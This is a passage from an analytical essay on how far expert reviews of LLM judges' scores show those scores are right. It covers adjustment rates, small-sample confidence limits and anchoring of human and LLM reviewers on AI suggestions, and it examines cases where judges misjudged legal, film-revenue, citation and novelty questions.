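The expert agreed with the judge on 16 of the 20 answers (80%). The expert confirmed all 13 "correct" labels but disagreed with four of the seven "incorrect" ones (57%), judging three of those answers fully correct and one partly correct.

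Every error was a correct answer that the judge marked wrong. The model answered 65% of the sample correctly according to the judge's labels and at least 80% according to the expert's.

Like percent agreement, the overall rate depends on how often the judge uses each label. If the same judge labelled one answer in ten incorrect and the expert overturned 57% of those labels, the overall rate would be about 6%. If it labelled half the answers incorrect, the rate would be about 29%.

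In *ECG-LLM*, the judge's mistakes all consisted of failing answers that should have passed, so a review of passes alone, like AISI's check of laboratory plans, would have missed them. A review has to sample both passes and fails and report the results for each separately.

Ahrens and colleagues write that they gave the expert a subset of "correct and incorrect labeled answers". It is unclear from this whether the expert could see the labels, and so whether the expert was reviewing scores or scoring independently. The split between the two labels is the same in both cases.

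### Size without a rate, and a rate without size

In *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, human annotators rescored 50 answers from a research agent on the judge's 0-to-10 scale. Their scores were within two points of the judge's on 92% of the answers; two markers choosing scores at random would be that close about 40% of the time. In general, the judge scored middling answers more harshly than people did. Those answers are the most likely to lie near a pass mark, where two points can easily change the verdict. The comparison doesn't describe the annotators as experts or make clear whether they saw the judge's scores, and the 92% figure doesn't show how many scores they left unchanged.

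AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, shows how far scores might move if an expert replaced every one. Claude Opus 4.6 graded handwritten computer graphics exams, and the course's instructor graded 20 of the same papers blind. The totals differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, and Claude's were 0.68 marks higher on average, so about 90% of the total difference came from papers that Claude scored higher than the instructor did. On a ten-point scale the average difference would be about 0.4, nearly three times the 0.15 in the example of 120 answers. The figures are at best a rough guide to research answers, because the exams had a marking scheme and AlGhamdi was both the instructor and the study's only author.

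People who have to produce the final grade themselves may change far more of what they are shown than reviewers who only check an LLM judge's output. *CoGrader* (2025) describes a tool that suggests scores and comments to instructors grading project reports. Instructors using one of its features adjusted or overrode 64% of the suggestions on average. That figure combines scores and comments, and an instructor may reword a comment without disagreeing with it, so the rate for scores alone could be much lower. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a few per cent is the normal rate.

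The number of judgements experts change is hard to interpret without the total they reviewed. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants reversed an average of 2.83 AI judgements per essay, which would be 28% if the AI made ten judgements on each essay and under 6% if it made 50.

### When nobody changes anything

A small review can miss fairly common errors. If experts would change a share p of all the judge's scores, and the reviews are independent, the probability that 50 reviews produce no changes is (1 − p)^50. This probability is 5% when p is 5.8%.

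(1 − 0.058)^50 = 0.05

If experts would change about 6% of a judge's scores, there is still a one in 20 chance that they would change none in a sample of 50. By the usual 95% standard, then, seeing no changes in 50 reviews is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 6%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of reviews. To bring it down to 1%, experts would have to review about 300 scores without changing any.

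The same calculation applies to some of the perfect results above. The expert in *ECG-LLM* confirmed all 13 "correct" labels, but up to 21% of such labels could still be wrong. In the Brain Researcher audit, the true rate could be as high as 22% for the 12 verdicts on tool choice and 18% for the 15 on answer keys.

Rates above zero are uncertain too. For 12 changes in 120 reviews, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 17%. For 11 disputes in 272 verdicts, it is about 2% to 7%. Both intervals assume that the reviewed scores are unrelated, and they would usually be wider where many criteria come from the same answer. The 1,270 judgements on DualGraph and its competitor are five opinions on each of 254 criteria, all from ten reports, so they provide less information than 1,270 unrelated judgements would.

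The mean absolute change is harder to estimate than the adjustment rate, because a few large errors can account for most of it. If one more of the 120 answers had needed a nine-point correction, the adjustment rate would have risen only from 10% to 10.8%, but the mean absolute change would have risen by half, from 0.15 to 0.225. Even if experts make no large corrections in 50 reviews, up to 6% of scores could still have large errors. If 6% of scores were off by five points, those errors alone would produce a mean absolute change of about 0.3.

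## What does a low rate of score changes establish?

When experts change few of an LLM judge's scores, they found most of those scores acceptable, but they might have given different scores on their own. Several studies have compared people who saw a model's suggestions with people who didn't. In some, people who saw the suggestions accepted many labels that people working without them would have left out. In others, the difference was small.

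### From "acceptable" to "the same score"

Suppose experts review 100 of a judge's scores and change five. To conclude that 95% of the judge's scores are the ones an expert would have given, we have to assume that the experts checked the 95 scores they left alone, agreed with them, and would have given the same scores without seeing the judge's first.

Each assumption can fail. A hurried expert may leave a score alone without checking it. An expert may also disagree slightly but keep the score, as Zhu and colleagues' guidelines allowed. Finally, the score and its explanation may change the expert's mind, through anchoring, deference to the judge or a good argument.

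The record looks the same in all these cases, because it contains only an unchanged score.

### A model of the adjustment rate

A simple equation shows how much the adjustment rate leaves open.

a = d·s + (1 − d)·u

Here a is the adjustment rate, d is the share of scores that the expert would have given differently unaided, s is the chance that the expert changes one of those scores, and u is the chance that the expert changes one of the others. An expert might change a score they would have given themselves because people are not perfectly consistent, or because they notice a new flaw after reading the judge's reasoning.

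The table shows five combinations that all produce an adjustment rate of 5%.

| Would have scored differently (d) | Changes those scores (s) | Changes the rest (u) | Adjustment rate (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 0% | – | 5% | 5% |

In the first row, the judge matches the expert on 95% of scores. In the third row, it matches on only 75%, but the expert leaves unchanged four out of five of the scores they disagree with. The expert therefore changes 5% of scores in both cases. Reviewing more scores would measure that rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show which case applies.

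Estimating s requires independent scoring, which measures d directly. If experts who can't see the judge's scores disagree with 25% of them, and reviewers change 5%, then s = a/d = 0.2, assuming u is zero. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses similar logic to estimate how often people accept AI advice when their first opinions weren't recorded. It measures how often an unaided group disagrees with the AI, then how much of that disagreement disappears in a group that saw the advice.

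If u is zero, d is at least as high as the adjustment rate, because experts can't change more scores than they disagree with. The last row shows that this minimum depends on u. The rate d measures how often experts disagree with the judge, not how often the judge is wrong, because some of the experts' own scores would be wrong.

Anchoring can make score changes smaller as well as rarer. Suppose experts scoring independently would differ from the judge on 25% of scores, by two points on average. The mean absolute difference across all scores would be 0.5 points. If reviewers change only a fifth of that 25%, and move each score halfway to the one they would have given independently, the mean absolute change is 0.25 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.05 points, a tenth of the real difference.

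### 410 annotators and GPT-4's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how people label text with and without a model's suggestions. They recruited 410 annotators online (350 according to the conference version). Their main experiment used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Annotators could give each quote any of 20 tags, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each quote, and a tag normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

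One group of annotators worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested tags as a plain list, a list labelled as coming from AI, or highlighted options in the form. The table shows what share of GPT-4's tags the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the tag | Unaided | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
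| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

At the usual threshold of three, the unaided annotators left out 60% of GPT-4's tags, so d is 0.60. Those who saw the suggestions left out 13% to 19%. If u is zero, s is between 0.22 and 0.32, so people removed less than a third of the tags they would not have chosen on their own. A researcher who ran only the review would have concluded that people disagreed with fewer than one in five of GPT-4's tags.

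The suggestions also changed how good GPT-4 appeared to be. Its average F1 score was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues treated the unaided annotators' tags as correct, and 0.79 when they used the tags of annotators who had seen a list of its suggestions. GPT-4's tags were the same in both calculations. For the tag on health education and support, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, showed a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.79, when annotators reviewed its suggestions instead.

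Haste doesn't seem to explain this. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group, though part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group and reported more confidence in their answers. So reviewers can be attentive and confident and still end up much closer to the model's answers than they would have been alone.

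The suggestions also made the annotators agree more with one another. Only 8% of GPT-4's tags were chosen by all five annotators when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the form highlighted the tags. Agreement among people who review the same scores is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, because seeing the scores may have produced the agreement.

This experiment doesn't show how far a specialist would defer to an LLM judge. The annotators were crowdworkers, who may be especially open to suggestion, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. The task was deliberately subjective, and unaided annotators showed only low to medium agreement with one another. The model was a late 2023 version of GPT-4, and it supplied tags rather than scores with reasons. There was no answer key, so some accepted suggestions may have corrected the annotators' omissions.

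### Four policy experts

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, ran a much smaller test with four international policy experts, one of them a specialist on India. The experts assigned topics to each paragraph of four interviews about Indian AI policy, using a list of 20 topics they had agreed on beforehand. Each expert worked on one interview unaided and on another with topics suggested by GPT-4, and had to check those suggestions and correct them where necessary.

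The table gives Cohen's kappa between the expert and GPT-4. Each row compares two different experts on the same interview.

| Interview | Expert unaided | Expert shown suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| D6 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| D7 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| D8 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| **Average** | **0.44** | **0.72** |

Choi and colleagues also report what share of GPT-4's topics the experts assigned, which allows the same calculation as for the crowdworkers. Unaided experts left out 56% of GPT-4's topics, and experts who saw the topics left out 29%. If u is zero, s is about 0.51, meaning these experts removed roughly half of the suggestions that unaided experts would not have made, compared with less than a third for the crowdworkers. This fits the idea that expertise reduces deference but doesn't eliminate it, although the tasks differed too much for a firm comparison.

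Unlike Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, the experts became much faster, reading 225 words per minute instead of 96. They may have checked less thoroughly, or the suggestions may have saved them from searching the list of topics.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts, citing an extremely small p-value. But their test treats the 176 paragraphs in each setting as independent evidence, although all come from four experts and four interviews. Agreement rose on all four interviews, which would happen by chance about one time in 16. The direction of the effect is believable, especially alongside the larger experiment, but its size is very uncertain.

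A study of mammograms also found that experience only partly protects readers from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. A reviewer who has just accepted a long run of sensible scores from an LLM judge is in a similar position.

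### Cases where the labels made little difference

Other comparisons found a much smaller effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check DeepSeek-V3's labels for 40 short Polish texts. The labels recorded which of 24 emotions and other reactions a text might evoke. The annotators' agreement with the model, and with each other, was 70% to 80%. When they later labelled texts without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers decided to keep showing the labels.

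In the equation, s was close to 1 for these two people. They were hardly passive, since they disagreed with a fifth or more of what they saw. But Langner and colleagues don't report the size of the fall or make clear whether the blind round used new texts. If it used the same 40 texts, the annotators may have remembered some of the model's labels.

In the pilot study *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 annotators mark where events in videos began and ended, and label the events with terms such as "normal" or "abnormal". Across 180 sessions, suggestions from an AI vision system cut the average time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent with one another. The annotators matched a human consensus about equally well with and without the suggestions, at 0.64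 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The suggestions seem to have standardized the boundaries of events without pulling people far from the consensus, though a study of this size could miss a modest shift.

Translation evaluators also seem not to have been swayed much by AI suggestions. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave them texts in which an AI system had already marked possible errors. Time per error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, annotation quality stayed the same, and the researchers found little automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

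Subjectivity alone can't explain why the results differ, because labelling emotions is at least as subjective as tagging conversations about vaccines. A better explanation may be how much people disagreed with the model before seeing its suggestions. Unaided annotators left out 60% of GPT-4's tags in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, so the suggestions could change many of their answers. Langner and colleagues' annotators already agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on most labels. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' results, kappa rose by more than 0.4 on the two interviews with the lowest unaided agreement and by about 0.1 on the other two. Some of that difference could be chance, because unusually low figures tend to be followed by higher ones.

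The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so there is no standard value of s that a reader can apply to a published adjustment rate.

### Accepting a score is not always deference

Defenders of score review can fairly reply that an expert corrects their own mistake when they accept a score because the judge's reasoning helped them notice something they had missed. This still counts in the equation as a disagreement that disappeared, so s falls even though the final score is better.

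Studies with reference scores can distinguish graders correcting their own errors from graders deferring to the AI. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), five experienced teachers and ten trainee teachers graded 50 English essays, then saw an AI system's scores and explanations and could revise their own scores. Quadratic-weighted kappa with the reference scores rose from 0.53 to 0.66 for the trainees and from 0.71 to 0.77 for the experienced teachers.

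The AI system alone scored 0.73. If the experts had copied it, they would also have ended at 0.73, so they probably accepted good suggestions more often than bad ones. However, the experts' improvement was not statistically significant, and the reference scores came from other teachers.

The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study in which medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, so it would be wrong to treat all the switches as deference or all of them as improvements.

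*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of people without specialist training. In it, 416 raters answered 3,957 questions with known answers, covering tasks such as fact-checking and spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. In one form of help, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about.

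| Majority of three raters | Unaided | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Right when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Right on all questions, Sonnet's help | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Right on all questions, Gemini's help | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the raters did better on questions that the models got right. But they caught 40% to 44% fewer of the models' errors, which are the cases that matter most when people check an LLM judge. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Also, neither form of help was a score review.

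### Does seeing the judge's reasoning help?

Score reviews often show the expert an explanation as well as a score. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 101 radiologists. GPT-4 diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. Diagnoses without reasoning raised it by 5 points, which was not a significant improvement.

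The figures from Spitzer and colleagues give little support for their conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians catch GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone (25% to 31%). Among those who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses, 63% to 80% followed a wrong first choice. These rates are based on only a few wrong diagnoses in each format. The experiment does provide good evidence that reasoning can help experts reach the right answer.

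Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated the parts of an explanation more carefully. Their non-specialist raters judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker had low confidence.

When raters saw only the search results and quotations that the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 62% unaided. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was 84% to 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lower than that of unaided raters where it was wrong.

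The benefit that defenders of score review cite is real, but much of it may come from the evidence rather than the score. It also depended on the raters' skill. In a later round, after the raters had practised and their unaided accuracy had risen, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate than unaided raters.

### Anchoring in LLM judges

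Replacing the human reviewers with a second LLM doesn't avoid the problem. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the instructions labeled the text a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

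Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With a pass mark of 4, Claude's pass rate for the same texts fell by 22 percentage points. The note contained more than the earlier score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4.1 sorted marketing campaign messages into three compliance categories, using human labels as the correct answers. The results allow an estimate of s for an LLM reviewer, again assuming that u is zero.

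| Earlier label shown to GPT-4.1 | Differs from it when unseen (d) | Differs from it when shown (a) | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes by an earlier classifier (222 messages) | 34% | 18% | 0.54 |
| Wrong labels assigned at random (219 messages) | 89% | 81% | 0.92 |

GPT-4.1 rejected most of the random labels even when it was shown them, but it was much more likely to accept the classifier's real mistakes. The two sets of messages differed in difficulty, since every message with a real mistake had already misled a classifier. Still, a judge's mistakes in practice are more like the classifier's mistakes than like random labels. A reviewer that catches nearly every planted error may therefore miss many plausible ones.

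Simple instructions didn't reliably prevent the effects of an earlier evaluation. A warning to ignore that evaluation prevented the loss of accuracy on the second set of messages, but it didn't reduce the drop in numerical scores on the one text where the researchers tested it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that the effect depends on the judge's instructions. Misleading labels had little effect on the judges under basic instructions. When the judges had to reason in steps, some became more susceptible, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B followed the labels almost every time. The models in both studies are older than the best judges of late 2026, which may be more or less susceptible.

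### What a low rate does show

A low adjustment rate is still informative, particularly about obvious errors. If the judge in the estuary example had awarded points for explaining the light surface layer, almost any attentive expert would have corrected the score, because the answer never mentions such a layer. The judge's actual mistake, accepting a comparison that can't separate two causes, is much easier to overlook.

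Suppose experts correct 90% of glaring errors and 20% of subtle ones. If they change 5% of scores, at most 5.6% of the scores can contain a glaring error (0.05/0.9), but up to 25% can contain a subtle one (0.05/0.2). A low rate of changes therefore implies that glaring errors are rare, but subtle ones could still be common. These limits hold only if the experts read the answers, because an expert who approves everything corrects no errors of either kind.

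A low rate also shows that the reviewers considered most of the scores defensible. A benchmark's developers can use a review to find out directly whether specialists would object to the published scores. But a review is the wrong measure if they want to claim that the judge can replace experts who score independently.

### Why a high rate need not condemn the judge

By the same equation, a high adjustment rate does not prove that the judge is bad. Experts will change scores on a vague criterion whatever the judge does. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning, and their agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.09). No judge could have given scores that all three would accept. If they had changed a judge's scores, the criterion would have been mainly at fault, even if every change counted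 against the judge.

Severe reviewers have a similar effect. Examiner A in the Thai bar study would presumably have lowered examiner B's and examiner C's scores on the disputed essays, just as A would have lowered an LLM judge's. Ordinary differences between graders can also produce many changes. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that two human graders of a computer vision exam differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. If either had corrected the other's marks wherever they differed, the adjustment rate would probably have been high, although both were qualified to grade the exam. The best of the 171 LLM set-ups tested had an average error of 1.64 marks.

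A high rate of score changes may also consist of trivial corrections. If experts move 60% of one judge's scores by half a point, the mean absolute change is 0.3 points. If they move 5% of another judge's scores by seven points, it is 0.35. Experts change the first judge's scores 12 times as often, but the average correction is slightly smaller and none of the scores is badly wrong.

A high rate of score changes is stronger evidence against the judge when experts working separately object to the same scores, as Zhu and colleagues' experts often did. Vague criteria and individual experts' strictness would tend to produce more scattered objections, unless the experts shared the same strict standard.

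## Where do LLM judges miss domain knowledge?

In the cases researchers have examined most closely, LLM judges disagreed with specialists more often because they weighted the relevant information differently than because they lacked a fact the specialist knew. Supplying a missing fact can correct an error of knowledge, but it may not correct an error of weighting.

In an early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski and colleagues (2024) found that an LLM judge agreed with lay users more often than with specialists. They asked specialists in dietetics and mental health to choose the better of two AI answers, and gave the judge the same task. The judge agreed with the specialists 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health, or 68% and 64% when told to act as an expert. The specialists agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time.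 Random choices would agree about half the time, so the judge's best results were 18 and 14 points above chance, compared with 25 and 22 for the specialists. Lay users agreed with the judge 80% of the time.

Those results are old, but later studies give concrete cases of what judges overlook.

### A missing legal argument

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on a sample case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave this exam to three models: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The official examining committee marked the models' judgments, and GPT-4o marked them separately using the evaluation criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each table cell gives the committee's mark, followed by GPT-4o's.

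| Part of the mark | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total out of 100** | **37 / 88** | **30 / 90** | **8 / 85** |

The committee's highest and lowest totals are 29 points apart, while GPT-4o's are 5 apart. A candidate needs at least 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The committee found fundamental errors in all three judgments and gave each fewer than 50 points, while GPT-4o gave each at least 85.

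The committee gave none of the models any points for legal provisions. Bielik repeated provisions from the case description without interpreting them, Claude cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1 relied on rulings that were irrelevant or misapplied. GPT-4o gave each model 28 points. The lack of a sound legal argument was decisive for the committee but made little difference to GPT-4o's marks. AISI's judge made a similar mistake on the petunia task when it accepted plans that didn't name the vector.

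A lack of legal knowledge can't fully explain GPT-4o's marks, because the model had the correct analysis to compare the judgments with. It may have compared them badly or treated any citation as good enough.

This test covered one 2024 LLM judge and three answers to one case. The committee knew that AI models had written the judgments, which could have made it harsher, although its members denied this. Prejudice might explain a few points of difference but is unlikely to explain 51 to 77, and it doesn't affect whether an article of law exists.

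### Correct content marked wrong

Judges also reject correct answers. In *ECG-LLM*, for example, the expert found that three of the seven answers the judge had failed were fully correct.

A case in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how LLM judges can miss domain knowledge. The paper tested whether judges could pick the best of two to four research reports on the same question. Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini had scored the reports using criteria specific to the question, and these scores determined which report was best. Annotators who had a PhD or were studying for one then checked the resulting order. The judges being tested compared the reports without those criteria.

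Two reports answering a question about the highest-grossing Chinese films correctly gave the takings of *Nezha 2* as "154.46 yi yuan". A yi is 100 million, so this is about 15.4 billion yuan, or $2.1 billion. Qwen3-235B took yi to mean "billion", which made the figure ten times too large, and called it fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Flash also called the figure impossibly high.

Liu and colleagues attribute the error to the judges not knowing the film, which came out in January 2025. A specialist in Chinese cinema would have recognized the number, but a judge could also have avoided the mistake by converting the unit correctly. The judges also applied their mistaken belief inconsistently, objecting to the figure in only one of the two reports that contained it.

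### Weak sources accepted

In another case from Liu and colleagues, two reports discussed neural networks that keep learning after their initial training. One had 40 real references, while the other had none but mentioned a "60.82% power reduction" and a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the report without references because it was more specific, while acknowledging that the report's citations might not be real.

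Doubts about the sources should have decided the comparison. The judge's reasoning included those doubts, but the judge still counted the precise figure in the report's favour. Telling it that the sources were doubtful would therefore probably not have helped, but instructing it to give no credit for figures without a traceable source might have.

### Criteria that are only partly met

A report can mention everything a criterion asks for without doing what the criterion is meant to test. The Polish committee wanted candidates to work out what the facts meant for the dispute, not just restate them correctly. It found Claude's account of the facts generally accurate but largely copied from the case description, and gave it 8 points for analysis, whereas GPT-4o gave it 27.

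This kind of generosity mattered more than Karp and colleagues suggest. In their figures, GPT-4o gave the three judgments 188 more points than the committee did. Legal provisions account for 84 of these points, analysis of the facts for 62, and logic for only 16. Karp and colleagues nonetheless attribute most of the gap to legal provisions and logic.

Judges can also be inconsistent about how fully an answer must meet a criterion. Liu and colleagues print o3-mini's marks for two reports on improving small language models. The reports compare reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. One criterion was that small models have too little capacity to learn complex reasoning through reinforcement learning. The judge gave Perplexity's report full credit for covering this "implicitly". Another criterion was that distillation avoids the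 cost and instability of reinforcement learning. The same report briefly mentioned that distillation was more stable, but the judge gave it no credit because it didn't make the link explicit.

The report would have scored 4 out of 18 instead of 6 if o3-mini had required an explicit statement both times, and 7 if it had accepted an implicit one both times. The other report scored 10, so it would still have ranked higher in either case. Liu and colleagues don't print expert marks for these items, so the example shows that o3-mini applied its standard unevenly, but not which mark was wrong.

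### Novelty

Whether an idea is new depends on what others have already published, so novelty should be hard to judge without knowing the field. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this skill. Its benchmark uses Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, to score human and AI peer reviews of machine-learning papers. To check this judge, 15 senior researchers scored the same extracts from reviews of 25 papers, using the same criteria.

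The last column of the table shows how often two markers' scores would be within one point of each other if they chose every score at random.

| Task | Scale | Kappa | Reported agreement | Within one point at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify what aspect of the paper a passage is about | Four topics | 0.69 | 78.4% exact | – |
| Rate how specific the evidence is | Three levels | 0.47 | 98.0% within one | 78% |
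| Rate how well earlier papers support a claim about novelty | Five levels | 0.33 | 75.7% within one | 52% |
| Decide whether a flaw is critical or minor | Two levels | 0.33 | 100% within one | 100% |

The judge was much better at identifying what a passage was about than at assessing a claim about novelty. Phan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the within-one figures that its disagreements with the researchers are "strictly minor boundary cases".

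The figures don't support this. The severity scale has only two levels, so every pair of marks is within one point, and a judge that marked at random would also get 100%. A one-point difference also matters on this scale. Phan and colleagues define a critical flaw as one that needs new experiments, a revised proof or a change to the main claims, while better wording can fix a minor one. On the novelty scale, which runs from −2 to +2, the judge and the researchers differed by at least two points, or half the length of the scale, on 24.3% of scores.

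Phan and colleagues also point to an F1 score of 0.880 for recognizing valid flaws as a sign of practical consistency. The judge and the researchers agreed on 78.2% of flaws. With that much agreement, the highest possible F1 for "valid" comes from a table in which the two never reject the same flaw:

highest F1 = 2 × 0.782 / (1 + 0.782) = 0.878

The published score is just above this limit, so the two figures probably come from slightly different calculations. They still suggest that the judge and the researchers hardly ever agreed that a particular criticism was invalid.

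One printed example shows how an LLM judge can go wrong when assessing novelty. One reviewer of a paper on helping AI models use outside knowledge called its techniques well known, while another called its two main components novel. The judge compared both claims with three earlier papers. It gave each claim the lowest score when comparing it with an irrelevant paper on combining images, and full marks when comparing it with papers on industrial defects and on audio-visual understanding.

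Phan and colleagues blame the irrelevant paper for lowering both scores. The full marks are a bigger problem, because the judge found that the same two papers supported both claims, that the techniques were old and that the components were new. Both claims can be true, since a new component can use familiar techniques, but a paper on detecting industrial defects can't show that nobody had built these components before. A specialist would look for the closest earlier work and compare the details.

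Some of the disagreement on novelty may come from the scale. A score of −2 can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim or that no evidence supports it, while 0 can mean that the evidence provided can't settle the claim. If a paper is irrelevant to the claim, one careful marker could therefore choose −2 and another 0, even if both know the field well.

### Presentation taken for substance

Two of Liu and colleagues' reports explained how to implement Streamable HTTP, a way for AI systems to exchange data with outside tools. The shorter report cited the official specification. The other was four times as long, with diagrams, code and many headings, and took its performance figures from a single blog. DeepSeek-V3 chose the longer report, and its reasons were almost all about structure.

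Liu and colleagues say they kept only groups of reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, so their benchmark probably understates how often length misleads a judge. It is unclear why this pair is an exception.

Good presentation doesn't explain every inflated score, however. The Polish committee described Bielik's judgment as so concise that it was incomprehensible, yet GPT-4o gave it 85, only five points less than it gave Claude's judgment of over 3,500 words. Karp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o overvalued style and length, but a judge that mainly rewarded fluent or lengthy writing would have scored the two judgments much further apart.

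A general tendency to give the same few high scores fits these marks better. Liu and colleagues found that judges scoring reports one at a time, without detailed criteria, most often gave 80 or 85 out of 100. The judges picked the better of two reports about 25 percentage points more often when they compared the reports directly. GPT-4o had criteria for the Polish exam, but its totals of 85, 88 and 90 fall in a similarly narrow range.

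### Why some judges are too generous and others too strict

GPT-4o was far too generous in the Polish exam, while the judge in *ECG-LLM* was too strict. The judges in the Brain Researcher audit were also mostly too strict, because they dismissed sources that partly supported a claim. The quality of the answers partly explains these differences. The Polish committee gave no judgment more than 37 out of 100, so GPT-4o had much more room to score too high than too low. In *ECG-LLM*, the expert considered 16 of the 20 answers correct, so most of the errors the judge could make were failing correct answers.

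The same judge can also be generous on one criterion and strict on another. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLM judges with three people trained in psychiatry. Both groups rated replies to 1,000 mental health conversations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The experts didn't know the source of each reply, which could be one of several AI models or a human. On average, the judge o4-mini scored empathy 0.58 points higher than the experts did, but informativeness 0.14 points lower.

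All four judges scored empathy higher than the experts did, by 0.58 to 0.82 points. On safety, they scored 0.12 to 0.25 points higher. Badawi and colleagues describe this bias as small, but the experts' safety scores already averaged about 4.7 out of 5, which left little room for higher ones. The table compares each judge's inflation with the gap between the experts' average and the maximum score.

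| Judge | Empathy | Share of possible inflation | Safety | Share of possible inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.64 | 67% | +0.12 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | +0.82 | 78% | +0.22 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.70 | 70% | +0.21 | 73% |
| o4-mini | +0.58 | 58% | +0.25 | 88% |

Measured this way, three of the four judges were about as generous on safety as on empathy, or more so.

The judges ranked the nine AI models on empathy in much the same order as the experts did. Their consistency with the experts was 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 means that a judge and the experts separated the models in exactly the same way. Subtracting a constant could therefore correct much of the inflation in the models' averages. On safety, consistency was only 0.26 to 0.69, and subtracting a constant can't correct errors in the ranking.

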